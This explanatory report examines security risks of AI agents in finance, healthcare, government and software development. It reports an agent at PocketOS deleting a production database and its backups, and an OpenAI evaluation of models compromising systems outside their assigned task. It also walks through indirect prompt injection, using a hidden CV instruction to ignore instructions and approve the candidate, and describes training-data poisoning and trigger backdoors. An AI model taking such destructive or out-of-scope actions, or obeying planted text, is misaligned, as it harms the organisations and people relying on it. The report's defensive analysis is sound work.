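# Securing large models and agents across their lifecycle in finance, healthcare, government and software development

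## How agents work, and what perimeters and content filters protect

A large model is a machine-learning system that generates text, code or decisions from the input it receives. Most people know these models as chatbots, which answer a question and leave a person to decide what to do with the answer. Banks, hospitals, public agencies and software teams have begun to connect large models to their own systems, where a model's output can directly look up a patient, amend a customer's account or change a program. Securing these systems means controlling what they can reveal and do, from the data that trains the model to the day the organisation switches it off. Organisations use two familiar kinds of control for this: perimeter defences, which keep outsiders off a network, and content moderation, which filters text. How much either control protects depends on how an agent works.

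### From a model to an agent

*Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines a large model as a learned mapping from a context, which may include text, images or video, to an output. The output has no effect until a person or a program acts on it.

An agent is a large model connected to tools that let it read data or change something outside the conversation. The harness is the software that connects the model to those tools. It supplies the model's context, runs its tool calls and stores its state between calls. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) uses the formula "Agent = Model + Harness" and counts all code and configuration other than the model as harness. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) defines the harness slightly more narrowly, excluding the model's weights and training data as well as whatever the agent works on,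 such as a codebase.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows one request through Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, which runs on the user's own machine. The user asks for an architecture diagram in the project's README, the file that introduces a codebase. Before the request reaches the model, the harness adds a list of the available tools, with a description of each and the arguments it takes. It also adds general instructions, rules on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask the user for approval, and the name of the current folder. Most of these items carry a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in descending order of priority) that indicates how much weight the model should give them.

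The model's response is then either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, which is structured output naming a tool and its arguments. In Bolin's example, the model requests a shell command that prints the README. The harness, rather than the model, runs the command, then appends the file's contents to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats, sometimes for hundreds of tool calls, until the model produces a closing message reporting that it has added the diagram. Bolin points out that a software agent's main output is often the code changed on the user's machine rather than this message.

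This repeated cycle, in which an agent reads context, decides, acts and updates its state, is the execution loop. The contents of the README enter the same prompt as the user's request, so if a stranger wrote part of that file, the model generates its next tool call partly from the stranger's words.

Whether a tool call succeeds depends on the agent's permissions, which are what its credentials technically allow it to read, write, send, pay for, run or delete. Codex's prompt describes the agent's permissions, but the description does not enforce them. Gertler and colleagues note that standing instructions of this kind are not enforced rules, and that a mandatory check needs a control outside the model's discretion. Codex enforces permissions with a sandbox, which limits what a program can access. Bolin notes that this sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex itself provides, and that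 tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits. An agent described as sandboxed may therefore have tools that the sandbox does not cover.

Gertler and colleagues use "permission" more narrowly, for the harness's policy on which actions run automatically, which need a person's approval and which are prohibited. They distinguish this policy from the sandbox because either can fail while the other works. An agent can delete files without authorisation while staying inside its sandbox, and a cautious approval policy cannot contain a process that has broken out. If a supplier reports a single "security layer", the buyer cannot tell which of these failures is possible.

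The same model also behaves differently in different harnesses. Gertler and colleagues cite a coding benchmark on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. They also cite a preliminary result from OpenAI, which evaluated how readily its models compromise computer systems outside their assigned task. OpenAI found that the measured propensity could fall more than a hundredfold under the production harness and system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), compared with a research set-up. OpenAI reported this figure itself, from one evaluation, so it does not show how large the effect would be elsewhere. It is still a good reason not to treat a safety test of a bare model as a test of the agent built on it.

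### What a perimeter checks

Perimeter defence consists of controls that keep outsiders off a network or system, such as firewalls, logins and gateways. They check who is connecting and from where. Older perimeter defences gave a machine some trust simply because it was inside the office network. Rose, Borchert and colleagues describe the move away from that assumption in *Zero Trust Architecture*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Under zero trust, a device gains no trust from its location or ownership, and the system authenticates and authorises both the user and the device before it opens a session to a resource.

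These controls work well and are just as necessary with agents. Someone without an account cannot query the hospital's model or reach the records behind it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists exposed endpoints and weak authentication among the ways that applications built on large models fail in operation. The ordinary remedies work for those failures. Gateways that enforce quotas also limit attackers who flood a service with compute-heavy queries.

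An agent already operates inside the perimeter. It connects to the database from an approved server with a valid credential because someone in the organisation set it up that way. A login check can correctly verify the server and credential without establishing what led the agent to send a particular query. Zero trust helps by limiting which resources each account can open, but an account that legitimately needs the payments system will still have access to it.

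### What content moderation checks

Content moderation uses filters to check whether text going into or out of a model is acceptable. Some filters look for keywords, and others are language models that a developer has prompted or trained to classify text as harmful or undesirable. Filters suit cases where the text itself is harmful, such as abuse, instructions for making a weapon, or a patient's name in an answer to the wrong person. If a chatbot has no tools, all of its output goes into its replies, so a filter on the replies can check everything it produces.

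Even there, the filter is a supplement to other defenses. NIST (2025) notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that attackers can also target the detection systems, which may fail on the same inputs as the model they monitor. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang add that changing a text's script, formatting or language can get the same meaning past a filter that checks wording.

Tools create a different problem, related to where the filter sits. *SafeHarness* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) discusses NeMo Guardrails and Llama Guard, which screen text at the conversational interface. When such a filter examines an agent's next tool call, it can check the call but not the document or tool result that prompted it. A correctly formed payment instruction looks the same whether it came from a clerk's request or a planted sentence. Lin and colleagues are proposing a rival design, which also filters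 incoming documents, and other developers could add such a filter too. This would help only to the extent that the planted text looks suspicious, which it may not.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Applications built on a model usually combine the developer's instructions with text from other sources, such as a user's question or a retrieved document, in a single prompt. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by writing text that the application intends as material to work on but the model treats as instructions.

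In direct prompt injection, the user attacks the system by typing something that overrides the developer's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a document, email, web page or tool result that an agent reads and then follows. NIST stresses that the indirect attacker is a third party and that the victim is often the user. The user may never see the text that caused the damage.

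A jailbreak differs from a prompt injection, although the terms are often blurred in ordinary use. NIST defines a jailbreak as a direct attack intended to get around restrictions on what the model may output, for instance by defeating its refusal to help with a crime. However, "jailbreak" describes the attacker's aim, while "direct" and "indirect" describe how the text reaches the model, so one attack can be both a jailbreak and indirect. NIST also lists jailbreaking among the techniques available to indirect attackers. The distinction matters for defence because a filter can look for the forbidden output that a jailbreak seeks, whereas an injection may seek nothing forbidden.

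David C gives a simple example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025. A recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV against a job's requirements. The candidate has hidden text in the CV instructing the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview. A filter could block the stock phrase for ignoring instructions, but David C warns that an attacker can rephrase it in endless ways. The filter also could not simply block requests to approve a candidate, because recruiters write them every day.

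David C's title refers to an older weakness in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent this because a database engine processes commands and data differently, and a properly built query guarantees that the engine will never run the data as a command. Large models have no equivalent guarantee. They predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. Training a model to favour the developer's instructions, or marking untrusted passages, makes a successful attack less likely but does not create that separation. David C therefore suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a trusted program that someone with fewer rights tricks into using its rights for them. He thinks prompt injection may never have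 a complete fix. That is a judgement about current models, not a proof, but he sensibly concludes that a large model may be the wrong component for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

### The same sentence with and without a database

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang observe that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. For example, suppose a recruiter pastes the CV into a chatbot without tools and asks for a summary. If the injection works, the summary is glowing. The recruiter may believe it, which would do real harm. But the attacker has obtained only text, which a recruiter who opens the CV can discard.

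Another agent might use the same model and read the same CV, with the same hidden sentence, but have credentials that allow it to write to the applicant database. The model generates a tool call that sets the candidate's status to "approved". The harness runs the call, and the database accepts the change because the agent has write permission. The record is now wrong for everyone who relies on it, and any later step that depends on the status field, such as sending out invitations, uses the false status.

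How bad this can get depends on what else the credentials cover. David C says the worst case is whatever could happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. The Australian Signals Directorate, in joint guidance written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, likewise says that an agent's privileges directly determine the level of risk it can introduce. Chatbots described as having no tools may still pose some of this risk, because NIST reports that researchers have used the display of images in a model's replies to send private data out of a system. A chatbot is therefore without tools only if no part of its interface can act as one, including features that people don't think of as tools.

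### Lifecycle and execution loop

The hidden sentence reaches the agent while it is running, but an attacker can also interfere long before that, for example by planting material in the model's training data. The lifecycle includes collecting training data, training the model, distributing it, operating it and retiring it. The execution loop is part of the operating stage. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) uses "lifecycle" in roughly this sense, as do Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, although neither work treats retirement as a separate stage.

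Published security frameworks use "lifecycle" for both. *AgentWard* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) presents a "lifecycle" architecture that begins when an agent starts up and loads its plugins. *Taming OpenClaw* (2026) divides an agent's "operational lifecycle" similarly. Lin and colleagues apply the term to the loop alone.

| Work | What "lifecycle" refers to | Stages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* | The model, from data to use | Data preparation, pre-training, post-training, deployment, usage |
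| Hashemi Natanzi and Tang | The model and the application around it | Collecting data, pretraining, alignment, packaging and the supply chain, document retrieval and memory, prompting, running tools, deployment and upkeep |
| Zhang and colleagues | A running agent, including start-up | Initialization, input, memory, decision, execution |
| *Taming OpenClaw* | A running agent, including start-up | Initialization, input, inference, decision, execution |
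| Lin and colleagues | The execution loop | Input processing, decision making, action execution, state update |

A buyer who overlooks how a paper defines "lifecycle" can be left with a large gap in protection. Lin and colleagues argue that their four layers of defence are sufficient for lifecycle coverage, and the claim is coherent on their definition. But their threat model assumes an attacker who cannot alter the model's weights or the harness's code, so the claim does not cover a model corrupted during training or swapped during distribution. Zhang and colleagues cover a somewhat earlier stage by inspecting plugins and other components before the agent starts work, but their coverage also begins after training has ended.

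### When every check passes

The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describes a hypothetical attack that could succeed even if perimeters and content filters work as designed. An organisation lets an agent handle procurement and, to avoid friction, gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. It reviews those permissions only at the start. An attacker later compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. Because the agent acts under its own trusted identity, the audit logs look legitimate and the attack is detected late. Every connection in the chain belongs to a system the organisation approved, and a request to pay a supplier contains nothing a content filter is designed to block.

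Which risks remain, then, when the user is authorised, the connection is legitimate and every sentence passes the filter?

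## What agents in the four sectors can read and do

The remaining risks depend on what the agent's own credentials allow it to read and do, which can be a great deal in banks, hospitals, public agencies and software teams. An agent in a hospital reads records about patients who took no part in the conversation, whereas a person who pastes a letter into a public chatbot chooses what to reveal. Much of this information stays sensitive for decades, and a hospital can't replace a leaked medical history the way a bank can replace a stolen card number within days.

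Organisations in these sectors also want agents to finish tasks, which usually means changing something. An agent that answers questions about a refund needs to read the account, and one that pays the refund also needs permission to move money.

### Records and actions in each sector

Most agents in finance still recommend actions for a person to decide on and carry out. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulate British financial firms, surveyed those firms in 2026. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's summary of the results, lists internal productivity, coding assistance and customer communications among the uses that firms accept. But according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026), the FCA has noted that agents can already manage payments and investments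 and transact with other agents.

Fraud detection shows how much an agent may need to read before it changes anything. *Agents of Change* (2026), by the trade body techUK, includes fraud and financial crime among its live deployments. To judge whether a payment is suspicious, an agent would typically need the customer's past payments and contact details, and some information about the people the customer pays. If the agent can also release or block payments, a wrong judgement can release a fraudulent payment or leave someone unable to pay rent. The bank can ask for a payment back, but the recipient may already have withdrawn the cash.

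A hospital documentation assistant listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. It may also read the patient's history, medication and test results. As long as it only drafts, the clinician can correct an error before signing. If an agent can enter orders for drugs, scans or referrals, other staff act on those orders. Once a pharmacist has dispensed a drug and a nurse has given it, cancelling the order in the record doesn't reverse the dose.

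Some public agencies are developing or planning agents to help them oversee markets. The FCA is developing one that it calls a market first responder, which will supervise about 9,000 small firms that report transactions in wholesale markets. National Law Review's *Agentic AI* (2026) reports that it will draw on data sets of a billion rows a day, and that the FCA wants it to free human supervisors for more complex work. The same article describes plans at the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, for agents that detect harm to consumers. These agents mainly influence whom officials look at. An agent with write access to benefit or tax files would have more direct power. Changing one status could stop a household's income, and the household might lose its home before the agency paid the arrears.

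In software development, Codex CLI, the coding agent whose execution loop Bolin describes, reads a project's files and runs commands on the developer's machine. That machine often holds secrets, the passwords and keys that programs use to log in to other systems. The developer's account may also have access to the release pipeline, the automated steps that build a program and deliver it to users, so one bad change could reach every customer who installs the update. Agents can also delete data. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* describes how an agent at PocketOS, which supplies software to automotive businesses, deleted a production database and its backups. The company's chief executive claimed that the agent had blanket permission to delete data without confirmation.

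The table below shows what full working credentials could allow in each sector. Any particular agent may have far less access.

| Sector and records | What an agent could read | What it could change | Where it could send data | What nobody can fully undo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finance: payments and account records | Balances, transactions, identity documents, fraud alerts | Payments, account limits, customer details, trades | Customers, other banks, payment services, outside agents | Money that the recipient has withdrawn; trades that have moved a price |
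| Healthcare: patient records and orders | Histories, test results, medication, consultation recordings | Notes, allergy lists, prescriptions, referrals, appointments | Pharmacies, laboratories, insurers, patients | A dose already given; a treatment missed |
| Government: benefit, tax and case files | Income, household and health details, informants' reports | Eligibility, payments, case status, official letters | Claimants, other agencies, courts, contractors | Hardship during a wrongful stop; exposure of an informant |
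| Software: source code, secrets and release pipelines | Private code, keys, customer data in test systems, known weaknesses | Code, server settings, databases, published releases | Code-hosting sites, package registries, cloud services, any site a command can reach | Data deleted along with its backups; a release that customers have already run |

Disclosure belongs in the last column for every sector because an organisation cannot undo it once an outsider has read the information. Read-only access is therefore less safe than it sounds. An agent that can read patient records and send email can cause permanent harm by disclosing the records, even if it never changes them.

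### Harmless records that become sensitive together

Organisations often decide who may see a record by looking at that record alone. An agent that searches several systems can combine facts into information that nobody has classified as sensitive, because nobody has stored it in one place.

Suppose a hospital's room calendar shows that an employee has an appointment in room 14 every third Tuesday. The building directory shows which clinic uses room 14, and the staff rota shows that the employee always takes the following day off. A colleague could see any one of these entries without learning much. Together, they suggest that the employee is having a course of treatment, and the clinic's name suggests what the treatment is for. An agent could include this inference in its answer to an innocent question about staffing, even if it had permission to open every record it used.

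Public agencies deliberately use the same effect. According to National Law Review, the CMA has a tool that scans public tender data for suspicious patterns. Bids for road contracts that reveal little individually may together show that the bidders have taken turns to win. Such a pattern is valuable evidence of a cartel, and leaking it before the investigation began would be damaging.

The number of combinations also grows faster than the number of systems. Five systems make 10 possible pairs and ten systems make 45, before counting combinations of three or more. A security team that reviews access to ten systems one at a time could approve all ten and still miss a pair that is risky when an agent has access to both.

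The agent's inference may also remain stored after the task ends. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang distinguish leaks from model weights, context, document stores, logs, memories and tool outputs, which need different remedies. They conclude that developers should evaluate privacy across the whole application. In the hospital example, restricting the room calendar afterwards would not remove a copy of the answer from the agent's memory or a log.

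### How permissions widen

Least privilege means granting only the permissions a task needs, for only as long as it needs them. Few people dispute this principle, but several ordinary features of agent projects lead to permissions well beyond that limit.

The most basic reason agents get broad access is that useful tasks cross several systems. To resolve a disputed card payment, an agent might read the customer's message, look up the transaction, check the merchant, issue a refund and write back. That requires access to email, account records and payments, whereas separate programs might each have had access to only one. Teleport's chief executive gives a plausible account of how permissions grow in TechRadar's *AI agents are creating a major security blind spot in financial services*, though the company sells access-control software and has a commercial interest in the problem. In this account,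 agents for tasks such as customer onboarding need data from many places and the infrastructure is complicated, so teams grant wide permissions as a shortcut. The developer also can't easily predict which records an agent will need, because the model chooses its steps as it goes. Unnecessary permissions are easy to overlook because they cause no symptoms, whereas a missing permission causes a visible failure on the first day.

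Giving an agent access to several systems also creates risks where those systems interact. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list a cross-tool confused deputy among the weaknesses of agents, in which material from one tool can lead the agent to misuse its rights in another. Reading a public complaints inbox is fairly harmless, and so is letting a careful clerk issue refunds. But if one agent can do both, strangers can try to trigger refunds by writing to the inbox.

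Agents also inherit rights that were granted for other purposes. An agent that works under an employee's login can do everything the employee's account allows. A caseworker may have access to every file in the region but open only those for her own cases, because she has no time to read others and would have to explain herself if she did. The agent has the same access without those restraints. The alternative is often a service account, a login that belongs to a program instead of a person. Several programs may share one, and each new program can bring a request for more rights, so the latest agent receives all the rights accumulated for the others. Both arrangements make the logs less informative, because the agent's actions appear under an identity that others use.

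Static credentials, such as passwords and long-lived keys, can keep working until somebody cancels them. In Teleport's *The 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026), 67% of organisations reported heavy use of them. If nobody cancels them when a project ends, a temporary permission becomes permanent. This seems to happen often. In *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), a survey by the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), 68% of organisations reviewed agents' permissions, but only 21% had a formal process for decommissioning agents and 19% were highly confident that they fully retired them. A credential that expires after an hour limits this problem even if nobody remembers to cancel it.

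Some agents start other agents, called sub-agents, and give each one part of a task. The simplest way to give sub-agents access is to copy the parent's credential to each of them. If a parent with access to six systems starts four sub-agents this way, five agents can reach all six systems, even though one of the sub-agents may only be summarising web pages. An attacker needs to mislead just one of the five. The organisation also can't shut off a single sub-agent by cancelling its credential, because they all share it. A harness can avoid both problems by issuing each sub-agent its own narrower credential, but then somebody has to work out what access each one needs.

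Organisations rely on human approval to catch what permissions let through, but this works less well as the number of requests grows. Suppose an agent submits 200 changes a day and one in a thousand is harmful. A reviewer who spends a minute on each would work for over three hours a day and see about one harmful change in a working week. Most people would start to approve by habit. Teleport adds that review procedures assume colleagues who hedge and ask questions when unsure, whereas an AI system may present a catastrophic change with the same confidence as a correct one.

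In the same survey, 43% of organisations said that AI systems changed their infrastructure without human oversight at least monthly, 12% said this never happened, and 7% did not know. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) reports in a press release on its own survey that, when an agent exceeds its scope, 38% of respondents require a person to approve the action, 24% require a log entry, and only 11% block the action automatically. Many organisations therefore depend on a reviewer's attention when an agent is already doing something unexpected.

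### How many organisations use agents, and with how much authority

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey conducted with the FCA, found that 86% of the 196 responding firms use AI. Generative AI makes up 56% of the systems they reported. Only 105 firms completed the full survey. Of those, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to do so within a year.

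The agents' authority remains narrow. Lewis Silkin reports that 2% of respondents had deployed agents with broad autonomy, which would be about two of the 105 firms. Fewer than 10% expected agents to approve outcomes for customers, execute trades or initiate payments, even counting planned deployments. Large American institutions, including JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater, also do not let AI decide trades, according to a *Financial Times* report that the Chinese news site 凤凰网 relayed in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026).

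These figures describe the firms that answered, and Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) warns against applying them to the whole sector. It also notes that the mix of respondents and the scope of the questions changed after the 2024 edition. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) put AI use at 75%, so some of the apparent rise to 86% may reflect who took part. Estimates can vary widely with the sample. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites an official survey from early 2025 in which only 21% of firms in finance and real estate had adopted AI, and says that larger firms drove early adoption across the economy.

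The Bank's survey also suggests that firms often rely on systems they understand poorly. Outside suppliers provide 53% of the systems that firms rated as most important. For systems built in-house, 77% of firms said they relied on deep technical understanding, compared with 24% for outside systems, where most relied instead on the supplier's assurances and contract terms. Firms widely reported human approval and reviews before deployment, but continued monitoring and tests for data leakage after launch were much less common. A review before launch will miss any permissions an agent gains during operation.

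Surveys elsewhere also find that large banks commonly use AI but rarely give it much authority. Central Banking's *Over 90% of Japan’s financial institutions use GenAI* (2026) reports on a Bank of Japan survey. The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* reports that Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, said nearly nine in ten significant euro area banks use generative AI. She also cited a survey in which 5% of asset managers gave AI autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over investment recommendations or trades. A Boston Consulting Group study of 26 systemically important banks found that at 88% of them, agents made up at most a tenth of AI applications, according to Börsianer's *Banken* (2026).

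Adoption is less advanced in some markets. In a Reserve Bank of India survey, 21% of institutions were implementing or developing AI, and even early adopters mostly kept to basic uses such as simple chatbots, according to Wadhwa, in *21% of surveyed banks, institutions implementing/developing AI*. Deccan Herald's *AI agents in banking* describes an Accenture survey in which about 23% of Asia-Pacific banks did not use agents. Only 23% governed agents through a formal lifecycle and access model, while 75% either had no formal governance, left it to individual business units or tracked agents centrally with limited control.

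Some surveys report much more autonomy than the Bank of England's 2%. CIO Dive cites a June 2026 CSA report in which 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 93% of those gave them autonomy. The Bank's figure is for broad autonomy, so both can be true. An agent that sorts incoming mail without approval has some autonomy, and so does one that trades. For security, it is more useful to know which actions an agent may take without approval than whether it has autonomy.

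EY and the research firm Oxford Economics surveyed 1,754 senior business and government leaders and found that 41% of organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions, 21% let them initiate financial transactions, and 19% let them sign and execute contracts (EY, 2026). The figure for transactions is more than twice the share of British financial firms that expect agents to initiate payments. Both results could be accurate, because EY covered many kinds of organisation and "initiating financial transactions" might include ordering office supplies under a spending limit.

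EY's combined figures and the banking surveys don't show how many hospitals let agents place orders or how many benefit offices let them change claims, and banks' caution about payments isn't evidence that hospitals are cautious about prescriptions. The Teleport survey gives a rough indication of agent use in managing servers and software. In it, 79% of respondents were evaluating or deploying agents, but only 13% felt extremely prepared for them. Actual use was probably lower than 79%, since that figure includes organisations that were still evaluating agents.

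### Why surveys of agent incidents disagree

In *Autonomous but Not Controlled*, 65% of respondents reported at least one incident related to an AI agent in the past year. The survey ran online in January 2026 and drew 418 responses from IT and security professionals. Token Security, which sells tools for discovering and controlling agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire, and CSA analysts interpreted the results.

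Headlines describe the respondents as "enterprises", but the survey counted individual professionals. A recruitment page that appears to belong to this survey, Cloud Security Alliance's *The Age of Autonomous Action*, invited volunteers to answer about 29 questions in five minutes, or about ten seconds each, and offered a prize draw. People who volunteer for a survey on unexpected agents may be more likely to have had trouble with them. The 65% figure therefore reasonably describes the people who replied but is not a reliable estimate for all enterprises.

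Of the organisations that had an incident, 61% reported data exposure, 43% operational disruption and 35% financial loss, according to The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents*. As a share of all respondents, data exposure comes to about 40% and financial loss to about 23%. The CSA also reports that no respondent said there was no material business impact. That is surprising, since one would expect some incidents to be trivial. Perhaps respondents counted only events that had harmed them, in which case the survey missed the small failures.

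The results depend heavily on what respondents count as an incident. Four days before the CSA released this survey, it announced another, which the agent-security company Zenity had paid for. In Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), 47% had experienced a security incident involving an agent in the past year, and 53% had seen agents exceed their intended permissions. *Report Connects AI Security Confidence, Likelihood of Breach* summarises a survey by FusionAuth, an identity-software supplier, in which 65% reported a confirmed incident and another 23% a near miss. EY reached 99% by counting any issue or near miss that required someone to intervene or repair the damage, including wrong actions that a control had blocked. It did not measure severity.

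| Survey | Who paid for or published it | What respondents reported | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teleport | Teleport, access-control supplier | A confirmed AI-related incident | 35% |
| Teleport | Teleport, access-control supplier | A confirmed or suspected AI-related incident | 59% |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Zenity, agent-security supplier | A security incident involving an agent, past year | 47% |
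| Cloud Security Alliance | Token Security, agent-security supplier | An incident related to an agent, past year | 65% |
| *Report Connects AI Security Confidence, Likelihood of Breach* | FusionAuth, identity-software supplier | A confirmed incident related to AI identity, past year | 65% |
| EY | EY, consultancy | An agent issue or near miss requiring intervention, past year | 99% |

The surveys also had different respondents, so wording explains only part of the spread in their results. They support the conclusion that many organisations with agents have had an incident, but they do not show how often attackers were responsible, because a mistaken configuration and a deliberate theft can both count as incidents.

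### Teleport's comparison of broad and restricted access

Teleport's survey goes further than the others in linking permissions with incidents. In December 2025, a market research company conducted telephone interviews with 205 people responsible for infrastructure security at organisations with 500 to more than 10,000 employees in seven industries. Seven in ten said their AI systems had more access than a person doing the same job would get (51% said slightly more and 19% significantly more). The incident rate was 76% at organisations with over-privileged AI systems and 17% at those that restricted access to what the task required.

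It isn't obvious how Teleport formed these groups. The report describes them by whether access exceeded what the task needed, but the only question it presents on the subject compares AI systems with people. The groups seem to come from that question, because if about 70% of organisations had an incident rate of 76% and the other 30% had a rate of 17%, the overall rate would be about 58%, close to the 59% that Teleport reports for confirmed and suspected incidents together. If so, the comparison includes suspected incidents, and the restricted group contains about 60 organisations, of which about ten had an incident.

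A gap of 59 percentage points is too large to put down to chance, even with groups of this size. But organisations that use agents heavily have more opportunities for an incident, and they may also grant more access because their agents do more. Teleport's result could therefore appear even if permissions had no effect. For example, it would appear if heavy users had a 90% chance of an incident, light users had a 5% chance, and heavy users made up about 84% of the over-privileged group and 14% of the restricted group. That would be a very strong link between heavy use and broad access, so heavy use probably doesn't account for the entire gap, but it could easily account for much of it.

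Teleport accepts this kind of explanation for differences between industries elsewhere in the same report. Incident rates were 84% in financial services, 79% in software, 55% in healthcare and biotechnology, and 44% in government and education. Teleport says the industries with the highest rates are probably further along in adoption, not inherently less secure. The sector figures are also rough. If the 205 interviews were split evenly across seven industries, each would have about 29, and a result of 55% would have a margin of error of about 18 points either way. The survey therefore isn't precise enough to show that hospitals have more incidents than public agencies.

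Similarly, organisations that felt confident in their AI deployment had an incident rate of 72%, compared with 33% for the rest. This is more plausibly because the confident organisations had deployed more AI than because confidence itself led to incidents.

Having an incident could also make an organisation more likely to report that an agent had too much access. Organisations usually investigate incidents and may discover the excess access that way, while others with equally loose permissions but no incident might never have checked. The same person answered the questions about incidents and access in the same interview, and no one inspected the actual permissions or logs.

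Teleport's publicity goes beyond this evidence. In the headline of its press release, Teleport (2026) claims that over-privileged systems "drive" incident rates 4.5 times higher, and Pitts (2026), in *2026 Research*, a post on the company's blog, claims that least privilege "decreases" them by the same factor. Even without the causal claim, "4.5x fewer incidents" is wrong, because Teleport measured the share of organisations with any incident, so an organisation with one incident counts the same as one with fifty. EY handles a comparable result more carefully, noting that its findings show correlation, not causation. Among organisations that reported a wrong action by an agent, 77% of those able to monitor, detect and recover across most or all of their agents had stopped every such action before it took effect, compared with 62% of the others.

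A better test would restrict permissions for some agents and not for others doing the same work, preferably at random, and then count incidents from logs under a definition fixed in advance. The case for restricting access is strong even without that test, because restrictions limit the damage from an incident whether or not they make incidents less frequent. If the database rejects deletion commands from an agent's account, the agent cannot use that account to delete patient records, whether the command came from an attacker, a model's mistake or a badly worded request.

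## Where attacks enter and why the two older defences miss them

An organisation has to know how an attacker could influence an agent before it can decide what to restrict. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang divide the lifecycle into eight stages, from data collection to maintenance, and ask what an attacker could control at each. They chose papers to cover the range of attacks and did not count incidents, so their survey shows where attacks can enter but not how often they do. The table below adds retirement as a ninth stage. Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues (2026), in *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems*, divide the lifecycle into 32 stages and note that most earlier frameworks leave out retirement.

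The last two columns assume that the institution buys its model from a supplier and that both defences work as designed.

| Stage | Who can attack | Harm to the institution | Perimeter defence | Content filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data collection | Anyone whose text the developer collects; people who label data | A model that repeats planted falsehoods or private details | No help, because the attack happens elsewhere | Removes some private or abusive text, but not plausible falsehoods |
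| Pretraining | People who planted data earlier; users who probe the finished model | Leaked training records; hidden triggers | Limits who can probe the model | Blocks recognisable personal data in replies, but not a hidden trigger |
| Alignment | People who write or rank example answers | A model that complies when it should refuse | No help, because these people have valid accounts | Catches some of the harmful text that results |
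| Packaging and supply chain | Anyone who can alter model files, add-ons or software libraries | Malicious code or an altered model inside the network | Little help, because staff chose the download | No help, because it checks text and not files |
| Retrieval and memory | Anyone who can add a document | False answers; disclosure of other documents | Little help, because outsiders may submit documents | Catches obvious instructions |
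| Prompting | Users; authors of text that the agent reads | Leaked data; forbidden output | Identifies users and limits their queries | Most useful here, but rewording can defeat it |
| Tool execution | Authors of text that the agent reads; tool suppliers | Unauthorised payments, orders or deletions | Little help, because the credential is valid | Little help, because the call looks routine |
| Deployment and maintenance | Outsiders who find exposed services; staff with access to logs | Outages, large bills, leaked logs | Most useful here, except against insiders | Little help |
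| Retirement | Anyone who obtains a leftover credential or copy | Access through a forgotten account; old data that still affects decisions | Helps only if someone has cancelled the credential | No help |

### Before the model reaches the institution

Developers train large models on websites, code repositories, books and other material, much of it written by strangers. An attacker can publish pages for the developer to collect, without breaking into anything. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang call this active poisoning, as opposed to passive contamination, in which personal details or outdated facts get in by accident. They note that the volume of training data dilutes poisoned pages but makes it impossible to check everything by hand. A bank's firewall can't stop an attack that took place on someone else's website, perhaps years before the bank bought the model.

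Pretraining compresses the collected text into the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Models can memorise rare or often repeated passages, and users can sometimes recover these by querying the model. In another attack, membership inference, the attacker estimates whether a particular record was in the training data. If a clinic had trained a model only on the records of its HIV patients, correctly inferring that someone's record was included would reveal their diagnosis. An output filter may have nothing to block, because the attacker can work from the model's confidence in its output and doesn't need the model to reproduce the record.

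Poisoned data can also leave a backdoor in a model, which makes it misbehave only when a particular trigger appears. The model can still pass a buyer's acceptance tests because those tests are unlikely to contain the trigger.

Alignment is further training that teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Batzolis and colleagues separate the people who prepare example answers from those who rank the model's answers, because each group can corrupt a different part of the process. Both groups work inside the developer's perimeter. Institutions can also weaken a model at this stage without any attacker. When a bank trains a model further on its own correspondence, the process rewards completing tasks, and the model may become less likely to refuse harmful requests. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend repeating the same safety tests after every such change.

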